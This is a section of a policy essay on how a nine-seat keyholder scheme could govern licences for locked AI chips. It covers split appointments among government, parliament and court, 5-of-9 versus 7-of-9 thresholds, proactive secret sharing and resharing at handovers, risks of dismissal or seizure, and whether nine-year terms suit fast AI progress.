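The schedule works much better if no single institution fills all the seats. Suppose the government chooses the keyholders for seats 1, 4 and 7, a two-thirds majority in parliament chooses those for seats 2, 5 and 8, and the supreme court chooses those for seats 3, 6 and 9. Each institution makes one appointment every three years. The institution that filled a seat also chooses its replacements and backups, and any draw for a stalled seat uses that institution's shortlist.

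A government that can fill only three of the nine seats can never reach the five needed for a majority, however many elections it wins, so longer terms would not be needed to stop it. Each institution's first three members would still draw lots, but only among that institution's three end dates, to keep the order of rotation intact.

Dividing the appointments among three appointers also changes which threshold is best. With a 7-of-9 threshold, the government's three keyholders could block an action by themselves, whereas with 5-of-9 they would need two more keyholders to either block or approve it. The 5-of-9 threshold is therefore better with three appointers, even though it fails with one.

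The schedule's weak point is that the appointers may not be independent. A party that controls two of them fills two of every three vacancies. With nine-year terms, it would control five keys after six years at the earliest, which is longer than an electoral term of four or five years. But one friendly keyholder from the third institution and one early departure could cut that to three years. Backups would address the early departure, but not the risk that a keyholder from the third institution sides with the party.

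A party with two thirds of parliament could probably change how the supreme court is chosen, or abolish the rotation schedule. Fidesz rewrote the rule for nominating Hungary's rate-setters when four seats were about to open. Dividing appointments protects against a government with an ordinary majority, but much less against one that can amend the constitution.

### New shares at every handover

A keyholder who leaves office may still have a copy of their share of the key. If nobody changed the shares, the former holders of seats 1 to 5 could combine their copies after the fifth handover and rebuild a 5-of-9 key. A government could also collect the copies by bribery or force, and it would have years to do so.

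Cryptographers solved much of this problem in the 1990s. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, described how to renew the shares periodically without changing the secret. In the earlier example of a key split among five people, the secret was 7 and the first three shares were 10, 15 and 22. The holders can add a second curve that equals zero where the first gives the secret, for example

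$$g(x) = x + x^2$$

The three shares grow by 2, 6 and 12, to 12, 21 and 34. Together they still give 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. But combining the first old share with the second and third new ones gives 3 × 10 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 1 instead of 7.

In practice the holders choose the second curve jointly. Each picks a random curve, sends every other holder one point on it, and adds up the points received. Herzberg and colleagues calculate that renewing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts the time an attacker has to steal enough of them from five years to one week. Their method assumes that all the holders can keep to a common clock. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse develop a version that still works when attackers delay messages, which is useful if the keyholders live in different countries.

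Renewal protects a fixed group, so a yearly handover to new keyholders needs an additional step, called resharing, which *Pivot* (2026) describes. Enough of the old holders each split their share into pieces for the new group, and each new holder combines the pieces they receive, without anyone rebuilding the key. The old holders must also prove that they split their real shares, because a false share would change the key without anyone noticing. The same procedure can change the number of keyholders or the threshold.

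Resharing suits AI chips because it leaves the public key unchanged, and in Petrie's design that key is fixed in the circuit. It also avoids giving so much power to whoever runs a device that counts signatures. Replacing the internet's root key, by contrast, takes several years, and introducing the new key in January 2025 was only one step, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The root key can be replaced only because operators can configure their software to trust a new one.

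Renewal protects against retired keyholders only if everyone erases their old shares at each handover. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) calls old shares useless after a refresh, since an attacker has to obtain enough of them from a single period. But the members of a staggered group serve together for years, so someone who leaves in Year 5 also held a share in Year 1. If five people kept their shares from Year 1, those shares still open the lock. A keyholder's promise to erase them is not enough. Tamper-resistant cards that never reveal their contents, and that witnesses destroy at the ceremony, would be more convincing.

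Resharing needs a quorum of the old group, so it also gives sitting keyholders some power over who joins them. At 7-of-9, any three could keep a newcomer out, much as Święczkowski kept out judges, while at 5-of-9 it would take five. *Ratification of Security Council Election Process Improvements* would give the Arbitrum council a comparable power, since it lets members change their keys but allows the council to veto a change that breaks the procedure.

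The rules could forbid new licences until the new member has a share. This would discourage holders from refusing to cooperate, but it would risk a shutdown every 30 June. A lower threshold is safer and has better mathematical support. Herzberg and colleagues' guarantee that the secret stays both hidden and recoverable requires enough honest holders to rebuild the key even when all the others are corrupt, so it covers 5-of-9 but not 7-of-9.

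### Re-election, dismissal and seizure

With a single appointer, the schedule fails if the governing party is re-elected. A party that governs for eight years fills eight of the nine seats, and it holds five keys in its fifth year and seven in its seventh. To keep it below the threshold through term length alone, keyholders would have to serve more than 18 years at 5-of-9 or more than 12 at 7-of-9, even if the party started with no allies among them and nobody left early. With three appointers, a re-elected government still has only three seats, unless it has also gained influence over the other two institutions, which is a real concern after eight years in power.

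The keyholders' terms would mean little without a rule that limits removal to serious misconduct and lets the accused stay until a court has decided. Shared keys add further protection. American commissioners lose their votes as soon as they are dismissed, but a dismissed keyholder's share keeps working until a quorum of the others reshares the key without it. With a 5-of-9 key, a government that dismissed five keyholders would leave only four, too few to give the successors working shares.

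This protection depends on where the cards holding the key shares are kept. If keyholders keep their cards at home, a government cannot cancel them by decree, but the cards are harder to destroy when someone retires. If the cards stay in a vault, as they do for the internet's root key, retirement is simple, but a government can easily lock a dismissed keyholder out of the building. Using vaults in several countries would reduce the risk of a lockout but not remove it. The protection would also shield a corrupt keyholder whom a court had properly removed, if enough colleagues refused to reshare the key.

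A government might ignore the keyholders and send soldiers to the data centre, but Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to withstand that. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that could be introduced sooner, using security features already common in AI chips. It would be weaker, although attacks on it might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. With either version, the chips would keep running until their current licences ran out. A three-month licence would therefore give whoever seized the building up to three months of computing, and perhaps time to bypass the lock.

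It would usually be easier to seize the people. If five of the nine lived in one country, its police could quickly collect five keys. Under a 5-of-9 threshold, no more than four should live or keep their cards in any one country, so the three appointers would have to choose some foreigners. Few governments would accept that for their own data centres. Without the four-person limit, the schedule protects mainly against a government that still wants to look lawful.

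### Is nine years too long for AI?

Nine years is a long time in AI development. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task leading AI models can complete four times out of five had been doubling about every four months. If that continued, it would double eleven or twelve times during one four-year government and more than 25 times during one keyholder's term, though nobody can forecast that far ahead. A keyholder chosen for understanding today's systems may have little idea how to assess a request in Year 8.

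This is a good objection to giving the keyholders rigid instructions, but a weaker one to their long terms, because the rules can change faster than the people. Aarne and Petrie suggest rules that lapse after about three months, which would let the keyholders adapt, and technical staff could explain each request. Replacing one member a year also brings in recent knowledge more often than replacing all nine every nine years. The keyholders mainly need the security to refuse a government, which does not go out of date as quickly as technical expertise.

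Fast AI progress also makes a single electoral term matter more. If AI systems could help a government entrench itself, a schedule that protects an institution for only two years would be much worse than one that protects it for four. Here, protection would start on the first day because both sides agreed on the founders, so it would not depend on completing the first nine-year rotation.

The locked chips may become obsolete before the keyholders' terms end. A government could wait for that to happen and then buy new chips without locks, leaving the keyholders in control of only the obsolete ones. To prevent this, the law would have to put every new generation of large clusters under the same keyholders. Hardware designers would also have to keep the locks working across generations, which nobody has shown to be possible.

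Terms could be shorter if three institutions shared the appointments. A party that controlled two of them would still need more than four years to control five of the nine seats, provided that terms were longer than six years, the party had no allies in the remaining seats and nobody left early. Seven-year terms would be long enough. However, nine seven-year terms cannot all end on the same date each year, so some seats would fall vacant close to elections.

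Long terms can also protect a former government's appointees. Sadurski (2026), in *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, warns that strictly obeying rules that a former government wrote to keep power after losing an election can perpetuate "an unacceptable status quo". If one party set up a keyholder arrangement and chose its own people as the nine founders, the arrangement would deserve that criticism, and the next government would have good reason to break the schedule.

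But every new government can say this about its predecessor's choices. The Venice Commission made a more usable distinction for Poland. In December 2024 it warned that dismissing all the Tribunal's sitting judges would breach European standards, but accepted the removal of those appointed to seats that were already full, according to ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize*. The same distinction would work for keyholders. A court could remove a keyholder whose appointment had broken the rules, but one lawfully chosen by the previous government would stay until the 30 June when that seat was next due to change hands.
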